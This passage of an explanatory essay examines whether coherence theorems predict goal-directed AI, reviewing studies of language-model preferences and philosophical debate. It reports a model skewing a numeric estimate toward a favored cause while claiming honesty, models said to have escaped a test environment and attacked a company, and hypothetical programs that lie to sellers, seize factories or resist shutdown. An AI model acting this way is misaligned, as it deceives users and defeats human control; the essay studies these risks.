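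Shah's recipe doesn't apply here, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes before seeing any choices. A kayak counts as the same outcome whether the alternative is a horse or a cloud storage account, so a model's preferences can turn out to be circular, like the fruit trader's. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge had fewer circular preferences, and the utilities fitted to their choices were more accurate.

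More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. This held even when the question gave no probabilities and the model had to supply its own, as with the result of a future election. Another test used 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad ending 0, a starting situation with a 70 percent chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. This applies the backward reasoning of the toy coherence theorem to outcomes that involve chance. Larger models followed this pattern more closely. The fit stayed poor when Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities, so a flexible fitting procedure can't fully explain the result.

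One of their trends points the other way. They asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum, usually larger, after a delay. They found that a hyperbolic curve fit the choices better as models got larger. Suppose an agent values M dollars in t months at M/(1 + 0.1t). It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which it values at only $682. If we push both payments back by two years, it values them at $294 and $326, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. Once the two years have passed, it will prefer the $1,000 again and might pay to switch. An exponential curve avoids this reversal because a given delay always reduces value by the same proportion.

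Mazeika and colleagues took the hyperbolic curve as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. Their questions always offered the $1,000 immediately, so they couldn't show whether models reverse their choices when both payments are delayed. If models do, greater capability has made them less coherent on this point.

### When the question changes

A model might choose whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so such a model's answers split evenly, which the fitted function treats as indifference. That is a sensible way to estimate a ranking, but it hides an exploitable inconsistency. A dealer who decided which fruit to name first could lead this model around the circle as easily as the original trader. Larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison, which suggests that the problem shrinks with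 scale.

The format of the question can matter more than the order. In the study's most widely discussed result, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, appeared willing to give up about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. This figure came from fitting a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

to the utility of saving N people from each country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b for Japan − b for the United States)/a. It reaches 10 when the two b's differ by 2.3 times a. So a small preference between countries can produce an extreme exchange rate if the model's answers barely respond to the number of lives.

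Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same countries but added a neutral option for having no preference. GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among the 11 countries, but a hierarchy reappeared when they removed the option. The two results don't strictly conflict, since someone with a faint preference might report none and still break ties the same way every time. They also averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they didn't recalculate the exchange rate. But a model that really valued one life as much as ten others would have had good reason to reject the neutral option.

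Khan and colleagues found similar instability in four other models. When they reversed the order of the answer options in international opinion survey questions, or asked for a number instead of words, a model's answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before a rating changed which cultural style of cover letter the models favored. Stated preferences can therefore be very consistent within one format and still shift when someone asks differently.

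### Prices that don't add up

An agent can rank options consistently and still have inconsistent exchange rates between them, which is how Alice lost her apples. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models for this. They gave each model a short description of someone's preferences and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In separate questions, they offered two items at listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good.

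Answers to the two kinds of question should agree. Suppose a model says the traveler would pay $300 for one room and $360 for another, and both rooms cost $250. The second offer is then $60 better, so the model should say that its price could rise by $60. Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and compared the average answers to distinguish persistent disagreements from random variation. They then found the dollar values that best fit all the answers together. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices.

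| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 |

Five of the models failed the statistical test in all nine groups of questions, and Qwen failed in four. The models clearly favored opposite offers in the two kinds of question in 2 to 13 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. The three proprietary models at the top of the table had the smallest errors for apartments and hotels, which loosely fits the prediction about capability, though the pattern is weaker for flights.

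These were estimates of what somebody else would pay, so they don't directly measure a model's own preferences. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues had no human results for comparison. The study still shows that a highly capable model can make judgments that no single set of dollar values fits, at least if an offer's worth is its value minus its price.

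### Preferences that don't improve the work

A stronger test is to fit a utility function to one kind of behavior and use it to predict another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice experiment on seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, so the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues reported extends beyond the older models.

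They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Panels of other models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check whether the models could do better or worse work when given a reason to.

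| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or one ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong urging to do well, or none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

If the models maximized the utility function fitted to their choices, they would have written better when the money went to something they ranked highly. That prediction failed. The models could write better, as the second row shows, but the outcomes they said they preferred had no reliable effect on their writing. The results look more like those of a system that mainly follows instructions and avoids helping with harm.

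*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar result using strategic games. It compared the preferences that models revealed in standard questionnaires with those inferred from their play. Models appeared much more concerned about the other player's payoff and the environment in the questionnaires than in the games.

In other settings, models' values do affect what they do. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave estimates that leaned toward the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was no more than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first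 estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly saying that it was giving an honest answer.

Betley and colleagues also asked models to break a tie for a user by choosing at random between leisure activities. Several models more often chose the activities they had elsewhere said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. Many of the biases were small, and Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue these values everywhere.

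The experimental designs may explain much of the difference. In the giraffe question, the estimate determines where the money goes, whereas an essay affects the sponsor's spending only if it wins. The bet also sets a good cause against a bad one, while many of Zhou and Ackerman's pairs compared two good outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The models did respond when the sponsor's cause was harmful. Models seem to act on some broad likes and dislikes, but there is much less evidence that they act on the detailed rankings that forced choices produce.

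### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Consistency of action raises different questions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by repeatedly aiming at the wrong result or by behaving unpredictably. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Four robots that are supposed to stop on a line illustrate the measure, with distances in centimeters.

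| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 past the line | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 3 before or 3 past, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2 past or 4 past, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2 before or 0.4 past, equally often | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on tasks ranging from science questions to repairing software. On questions that led models to reason for longer, a larger share of the error came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a longer chain of argument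 may be able to reach more of the available answers.

Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the error. They concluded that advanced AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

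RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments, incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3, a family of Google models, it fell on four of five groups of questions. He also objected that under the paper's measure, a model with tiny errors could count as highly incoherent if nearly all of them came from variance, like the last robot in the table, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He argued that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from having the wrong goal.

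One of the paper's researchers replied that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The team later revised its blog post and renamed the measure "error-incoherence". Another reply defended the main point, arguing that developers work hard to reduce total error, but nothing in that work obviously determines whether the remaining errors will be consistent. The finding about longer reasoning is also much more robust than the one about size.

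Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they used tasks where they believe the score was close to what people wanted. If developers trained a capable model on a badly chosen score, it could become very good at pursuing the wrong result, and bias might make up most of its error. So we can't use these experiments to forecast how often training will produce such a model.

### Whether variance is incoherence

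The inconsistency that coherence theorems forbid is different from variance. A fruit trader who makes the same circular series of trades every day shows no variance, but pays three cents each time. Someone who is indifferent between apples and pears can choose between them by tossing a coin every morning without violating any axiom. Randomizing deliberately can also be sensible, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses.

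Varying its answers can still make a model less accurate when a question has one correct answer. Suppose a model assigns accurate probabilities of 0.6 to answer A and 0.4 to answer B. If it always answers A, it is right 60 percent of the time. If it answers at random in proportion to these probabilities, it is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, so an agent that wanted correct answers would always answer A.

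However, a model may reason differently in each run and reach different beliefs. It could then choose the best answer according to its beliefs in that run, and the variation would reflect differences between runs, not a conflict within any one of them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several runs reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs combined. But averaging can't undo an action an AI system has already taken, such as mistakenly deleting a file or sending a payment.

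Variance matters most for goals that would have to persist across runs. If a model fails differently each time, its failures are poor evidence of one hidden purpose. A low share of variance isn't evidence of a purpose either, as the broken model shows.

### Tasks that take a person a day

Evidence about long tasks is more favorable to the coherence forecast. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

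To see how large this change is, suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of human work. With a one-hour horizon, it would complete a ten-hour task about 0.1 percent of the time. With a 27-hour horizon, it would succeed about 77 percent of the time. Even then, it would reach 90 percent success only on tasks of about four hours or less, so a long horizon doesn't mean a model is reliable on long tasks.

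This is compatible with the result about longer reasoning, because variance's share of the error can rise with task length even while total error falls at every length. The models behind the November figures are also much more capable than those Hägele and colleagues tested.

If long tasks demand coherence, as Ruthenis argued, these figures show that models are acquiring a good deal of it. But the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, so a high score doesn't show that a model uses all its resources, such as computing power, efficiently.

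The figures are even weaker evidence about goals, because the evaluators choose the task and decide what counts as success. A model could work for days building a program in one run and for days dismantling an identical one in the next, and both runs would count as successes. The tests don't measure what a model would do without a task, or whether it would try to keep extra money or computing power once it had finished.

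The case Yudkowsky cited in 2026 has the same limitation. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on the test. This is evidence that the models persistently pursued a result, but not that they had a goal that would outlast the test.

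### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

To detect steering, we have to ask how well a proposed goal explains behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this. It defines a system as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict the system's decisions by assuming it is optimizing that function. The measure compares these predictions with random guessing.

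Suppose a mouse in a maze reaches a series of junctions, each with one path toward some cheese and one away from it. If it takes the path toward the cheese with probability p, then the best prediction based on wanting cheese improves on a coin toss by

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per junction, for p of at least one-half. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 1. One that does so 80 percent of the time scores about 0.28, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

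MacDermott and colleagues note that any such measure has to deal with trivial utility functions. Theirs lets the researcher exclude the system's own actions from the things that can have utility. We can then ask whether the mouse is optimizing its position in the maze, but not whether it is optimizing its exact sequence of turns. The twitching robot would score 0 if its twitches didn't affect anything that can have utility. MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure only in small simulated environments, though they hope to apply it to the internal states of neural networks.

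A system may also score low because it lacks ability, rather than because it isn't pursuing the goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that separates these explanations. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), evaluators first estimate a system's abilities in controlled settings, then calculate the best it could do with those abilities and compare that with what it does. Suppose a language model can find the right file 90 percent of the time when that is its only task and, when given the file, can correct it 80 percent of the time. If these abilities are independent, it should be able to do both 72 percent of the time. If it does both only 36 percent of the time, it achieves half of what its abilities allow. The measure shows how fully a model pursues an assigned task, so a perfectly obedient assistant would get the highest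 score.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a maze with no cheese, where every path fits equally well with wanting cheese. The measure gives every path a score of 0, which seems right, because watching a mouse in that maze can't tell us whether it likes cheese.

A harder problem is deciding what the goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. All three goals would lead it along the same path, so the score can't distinguish them. Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem, since researchers who train a program to recognize goals in a network's internal activity must still decide which goal each example has. Goals are also harder to infer when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what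 the other will do. A mouse that walks away may be bluffing, or may just have a poor sense of smell. Calculating the best strategies quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

Rajcic and Søgaard correctly conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes, but that fit can still be informative. We can replace the cheese with bread, move the cheese to another corner, or feed the mouse first. After each change, some goals that used to predict the same behavior predict different behavior. As with the balloons in Orseau and colleagues' grid, the observer has to list the goals to compare, but the mouse's behavior then determines which goal predicts best.

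## What the theorems add once an agent is assumed to care about outcomes

Suppose a mouse heads for the cheese wherever researchers put it, ignores the bread, and still seeks cheese after a meal. The researchers conclude from these experiments, without using the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, that the mouse wants cheese. They can still use the theorem to learn something about the mouse, but only because they already know what it wants.

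### Two parts of the argument

One reply to Yudkowsky's 2026 comment splits the case for dangerous AI into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the person making the argument has to give a reason why it would. The second is that a competent enough agent that cares about outcomes will protect itself and gather resources. Competence alone doesn't imply this behavior, because a competent agent might only want to act at random, like Shah's robot.

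Coherence arguments bear on the second claim. The reply's writer accepted Yudkowsky's point about training as a good reason to believe the first, since developers already reward AI systems for final results that a computer can check. The writer also had a very strong default expectation that powerful AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem rules out exceptions, and the writer thought the possibility of exceptions was important for anyone trying to build a safe system.

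Coherence usually means doing well by one's own preferences, whatever they are about. We could make goal-directed behavior follow from coherence by calling an agent coherent only if it is good at bringing about future outcomes, but it would follow only because we had put it into the definition.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had read the argument similarly in a review of Shah's essay. She thought Yudkowsky was claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it. On this reading, Shah refuted a claim that Yudkowsky hadn't made. Shah's view was close to hers. He wrote that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think, and that he was correcting an impression readers came away with, whether or not Yudkowsky had intended it.

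Yudkowsky's examples support the conditional reading. He stipulates that Robert, the hospital administrator, wants only to save lives, and he says that logic can't prove that all apples are equally valuable. A commenter who defended him on these grounds admitted to once thinking the same essays proved more about AI risk than they do.

Kosoy didn't think the conditional claim achieved much, though. She agreed with Shah that it is vacuous without further constraints, and her preferred model of how an agent learns about a complex world doesn't look much like expected utility maximization. She concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions for studying goal-directed agents.

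Kosoy and Shah disagreed more about whether people need such agents. Kosoy argued that protecting the world from dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term planning, which is goal-directed almost by definition. Shah answered that a program could find good plans for people to carry out without pursuing goals of its own, much as navigation software does. Kosoy replied that navigation software works within a map somebody gave it, while a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world. She added that if people blindly followed plans they couldn't understand, they would become extensions of the machine. By then Shah had become more inclined to expect goal-directed AI, because he now thought reinforcement learning with large neural networks might be enough to produce very powerful systems. Their disagreement was about engineering, and neither of them appealed to a coherence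 theorem.

### One exchange rate

Suppose a museum uses a program to bid at auctions, and we already know the program wants the museum to own a certain painting or, failing that, a certain manuscript. The museum can afford only one. We find that the program is indifferent between getting the manuscript for certain and having a 60 percent chance of the painting, with nothing otherwise. If getting neither has a utility of 0 and getting the painting has a utility of 1, then getting the manuscript has a utility of 0.6.

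The theorem lets us make many predictions from this one observation. Suppose the program must choose between an auction with a 40 percent chance of winning the painting and one with a 60 percent chance of winning the manuscript. The first is worth 0.40 and the second 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it should bid on the painting. If its chance of winning the painting drops to 35 percent, it should bid on the manuscript. We can predict both choices without observing them because independence guarantees that the exchange rate we found when the manuscript was certain still holds when it isn't.

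Shah describes the theorem as a way of summarizing choices. With ten possible purchases, there are 45 pairs, and without any axioms we would have to list the program's choice from each. Transitivity lets us replace the list with a ranking of the ten purchases. Once we allow gambles, there are infinitely many pairs, but the theorem lets us work out every choice from ten numbers, one for each purchase, though it doesn't restrict what those numbers are.

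The museum's program could therefore fit the theorem, and value the manuscript at 0.6, while having very different goals. It might lose interest as soon as the museum owns the painting. It might want the museum to keep the painting for a century, which would give the program a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It might also want things that have nothing to do with art.

James Dreier, whose test for circular preferences came up earlier, thought it misleading to treat "maximize your expected utility" as advice. If someone's preferences violate the axioms, they have no utility function to maximize, and if their preferences satisfy the axioms, they are already maximizing one. Similarly, someone predicting a machine's behavior can use the theorem to extend what they know about its preferences to new gambles, but they have to learn those initial preferences some other way.

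### A buyer that dislikes lying

Suppose the program can raise its chance of buying the painting from 50 to 90 percent by lying to the seller, but dislikes lying. If each lie lowers its utility by 0.2, lying has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for honesty, so it lies. If each lie lowers its utility by 0.5, lying has an expected utility of only 0.4, so it tells the truth. Either way, the program is coherent. The theorem requires only that it treat the same kind of lie consistently when the odds change.

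If a lie lowered its utility by more than 1, the program would never lie for the painting, because no improvement in its chances of getting the painting could make up for that. But it might still lie for a large enough collection of paintings. To refuse in every case, it would have to rank honesty above any quantity of art. This violates the continuity axiom, because the program would reject any chance of lying, however small, in return for a better painting. If it gave the same priority to not misleading a seller by accident, it would pay a fixed fee to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of doing so, and the same fee to remove a risk a thousand times smaller.

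In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales calls this kind of behavior quasi-exploitable. The program gets a little more safety each time it pays, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though its spending may look extravagant. Bales notes that nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for every agent that violates continuity. He also doubts that such agents would be easy to swindle, because a stranger who promised to prevent an infinitely bad outcome for £100 might be lying, and there would probably be better ways to spend the money.

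An agent may lose very little in practice by following absolute rules. On days when no seller tempts it to lie, the museum's program behaves just like one that cares only about art. One commenter doubted that someone who wants to be rich but won't murder anyone would get any richer by working out that a murder is worth exactly −$28,034,771.91. Another suggested that coherence arguments still work for preferences about several future times or long future periods, and start to fail only when an agent cares more about its immediate actions than about everything they lead to.

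### Whether the path can go into the result

Steven Byrnes argued in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) that some of the preferences people would most like AI systems to have are about the path and can't be rewritten as preferences about a later state. His example is "the humans will remain in control." An AI system that only wanted people to be in control eventually could take over now and give control back much later.

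Byrnes sketched a paperclip maker that scores each plan on how many paperclips there will be and on how well the plan fits the idea of humans remaining in control. Suppose each paperclip adds 1 point and human control adds 50. The table compares a program that checks only who is in control at the end with one that requires humans to stay in control throughout.

| Plan | Paperclips | Score if only the end counts | Score if the whole period counts |
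|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the factories, return control after ten years | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Ask permission at every step | 60 | 110 | 110 |

One program temporarily seizes the factories, while another spends ten years asking permission. If the final states differ only in the number of paperclips, no bonus for the final state can depend on whether the program seized power or asked permission.

In reality, a seizure of power would leave traces, such as newspaper archives. But as with Byrnes's history ledger, a program that cared only about the traces could seize the factories and then destroy the archives. So even if a perfect rewriting is possible in principle, a version a machine could use would often lead to different behavior.

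The table also shows a weakness in the sketch, since the second program seizes the factories too if human control counts for less than 40 points. A critic told Byrnes that he had avoided the hard part by leaving the trade-off vague, and challenged him to write down the utility function for a toy world. The critic suspected that a function with the right properties would be complex, and so unlikely to arise in training. Byrnes agreed that he hadn't written one down. He had also said that how an AI system would apply a concept like human control in unfamiliar situations was a hard and open question. His example shows that such preferences are coherent, but not how to build them, which is much harder.

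### Whether mixed preferences would last

An AI system could start out caring about both outcomes and methods and end up caring only about outcomes. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) considers three reasons to expect this. He strongly expects superintelligent systems to have some preferences about outcomes, and disputes only the claim that they must have no other preferences.

The first reason is competition, since a system that never lies will sometimes lose to one that does. Byrnes answers that an AI system that doesn't care only about outcomes could still become powerful enough to prevent any rival from appearing. That answer depends on his expectation that one system will dominate, so it would not help much if there were many evenly matched systems. A commenter in another discussion offered a better reply for that case, arguing that agents visibly committed to honesty will find it easier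 to get others to cooperate with them. But as someone answered, it is also easy and useful to learn to be honest except when one can definitely get away with lying.

The second reason is that the system might change as it reflects. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested that if part of an AI system is goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest. Grace's argument that weak goals become stronger is related, but a dislike of lying need not be a weak goal or an inconsistency. Byrnes thinks people mistakenly imagine such preferences as rules that the system follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend will use all their intelligence to be one. Similarly, Byrnes's paperclip maker would give a low score to a plan to delete its concern for human control, as long as it noticed that the plan would do this.

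Byrnes takes the third reason, training, most seriously. As training methods improve, they may come closer to producing a system that pursues only a high score. He considers this a real and frightening possibility for the usual kinds of reinforcement learning. He believes the human brain produces compassion through a different kind of reward, so a solution probably exists, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

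### The painting and the manuscript

The argument so far assumes that a capable agent that wants certain outcomes will have a utility function over them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that this follows, even for agents that never waste anything. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he reviews the commonly cited results and finds that none shows that every agent without a utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem, which is, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

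Thornley concentrates on completeness, the axiom that an agent can always compare two options. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what he calls a preferential gap. We can tell which by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two $10 bills will choose whichever one comes with an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

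Suppose the museum's program has a gap of this kind. It has no preference between the painting and the manuscript, and adding or subtracting $100 doesn't create one, though it always prefers more money to less when everything else is equal. No utility function can represent these preferences. The manuscript would need the same utility as the painting and also the same utility as the painting minus $100, but the painting must have a higher utility than the painting minus $100 because the program prefers more money.

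A dealer might be able to exploit this. The dealer first offers the manuscript for the museum's painting, then offers to return the painting for the manuscript and $100. The program's preferences don't rule out either trade.

| First offer | Second offer | What the museum ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None | Painting |
| Accept | Refuse | Manuscript |
| Accept | Accept | Painting, minus $100 |

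The last row is a dominated strategy, since the museum could have kept its painting. But the program's preferences don't force it to accept both offers. Thornley proposes that the program never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the painting, it won't accept the painting minus $100. It keeps the manuscript, which it doesn't consider any worse than the painting, and still has no utility function.

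Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the program act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. With that foresight, it gives up the painting only if at least one later option is no worse than the painting. The rule would conflict with the program's preferences if it forbade a later option for being worse than the painting when the only alternative was worse still. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than the painting, so the program would have kept the painting.

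### Ways to close the gap

Johan Gustafsson is the main defender of the view that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he tries to show that agents who violate them would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they faced. To defend the completeness axiom, he relies on the principle that a choice's rationality depends only on what the agent can still reach. If so, paying the $100 at the second step can't be irrational, because the program has already given up the painting. Since accepting both offers is irrational, the mistake must be the first swap. Gustafsson derives from this a general duty to avoid such situations and uses it to construct a series of offers in which the program's preferences force it to lose.

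Thornley replies that the principle may correctly describe rationality without describing how machines behave. An advanced AI system can remember what it gave up and has good reason to take that into account, because doing so protects it from the dealer. A commenter made a similar point about the duty to avoid such situations, asking why an agent should stay away from a choice if it can choose well once it gets there. I think Thornley has the stronger argument if the aim is to predict behavior.

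Wentworth's earlier rule was that agents with preference gaps should trade only for something they strictly prefer. This rule also stops the dealer from exploiting the program, because the program never makes the first swap. But if the dealer would have returned the painting with $100 added, the program misses out on the $100. Thornley's rule avoids this loss only if the program looks ahead and counts the extra $100 as part of what it would turn down by keeping the painting.

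One reply is that capable agents would fill the gaps in their preferences because doing so benefits them. Wentworth had argued that we can view an agent with gaps as a committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he reports a counterargument from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who expects the members to make contracts with one another. Suppose a curator and a librarian run a museum together and will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first is worth 3 to the curator and −1 to the librarian, and the second is worth −1 to the curator and 3 to the librarian. Because each can veto, they would refuse either offer. But if they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each has an expected gain of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The committee then behaves like a single utility maximizer whose utility is the sum of the two members' values.

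This raises the standard from avoiding certain losses, which Thornley's program already does, to never passing up a gain. It is reasonable to expect a very capable system to meet the higher standard if it consists of parts that can bargain. But as one commenter objected, an agent may be unable to compare two things because it lacks information or computing power, and then it has no separate parts, like the curator and the librarian, that could sign a contract.

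Someone else asked whether the preferences of an agent that follows Thornley's rule would look complete to anyone who saw only its choices. Thornley answered that they would after enough refusals. Once the program has turned down the painting, it will always choose the manuscript over the painting minus $100, as if it preferred the manuscript. It acts as if its preferences were complete once it has turned down, for every gap between two options, something better than one of them. A program that has just started work hasn't turned down anything, so its gaps can still affect what it does.

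Other critics objected to the essay's title, arguing that if a coherence theorem is any result that derives a useful property from consistency conditions, then the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously one. Thornley accepts this but points out that the usual argument for a utility function still needs a premise that none of these theorems supplies. One critic also challenged him to describe a powerful and useful AI system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem foolish. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts that AI systems will have incomplete preferences, but Thornley claimed only that money pumps give us little reason to expect complete ones.

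Gaps in its preferences also wouldn't make an AI system harmless. The museum's program still prefers more money to less and might take extreme measures to get it. Thornley has since proposed designing AI systems with particular gaps so that they don't resist being switched off, but the designers would be choosing those gaps deliberately.

### An empty conclusion or an unsupported one

Shah and Thornley both deny that a useful prediction about AI follows from the premise that an agent avoids waste. Shah grants that a capable agent maximizes expected utility but objects that this predicts nothing, while Thornley thinks the conclusion would be informative but doesn't follow from the premise.

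Which objection applies depends on how we describe outcomes. If an outcome is just what the museum ends up owning, Thornley's program isn't an expected utility maximizer, even though it never falls for the dealer's trick. If an outcome is a complete history, Shah's recipe gives a utility function that fits all of the program's choices, but it would do the same for any other program. So a defender can't answer Thornley by describing outcomes in more detail without running into Shah's objection. The defender has to answer Thornley by showing that capable agents will fill the gaps in their preferences, as Soares tried to do, and answer Shah by saying what those agents will care about.

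Bales separates the same issues by dividing the argument into premises. One premise, which Thornley's criticism targets, is that agents who violate any of the axioms are open to exploitation. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model behavior, not to describe how an AI system actually makes decisions. He defines a preference as a disposition to choose, which leaves less room for preference gaps that never affect a choice. He still rejects the premise because of the continuity axiom.

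Bales also doubts the second premise, that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can give them circular preferences. If Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X to Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Yet such boards survive in ruthless competition. To exploit circular preferences, someone has to know about them and have the right goods to offer, and most swindlers find it easier to lie. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort and computing power that might be more useful elsewhere, such as in learning how the stock market works. Bales thinks we can say at most that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems toward behaving like expected utility maximizers, mainly in situations they are likely to meet.

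The last premise is that knowing an AI system maximizes expected utility would help us predict what it does. Bales rejects it for the same reason as Shah. He suggests restricting the possible utility functions by studying how developers train current systems, or by arguing that capable systems will have fairly simple goals. But he notes that if we learned enough about an AI system's goals to do this, we might learn more from that knowledge than from the expected utility model itself.
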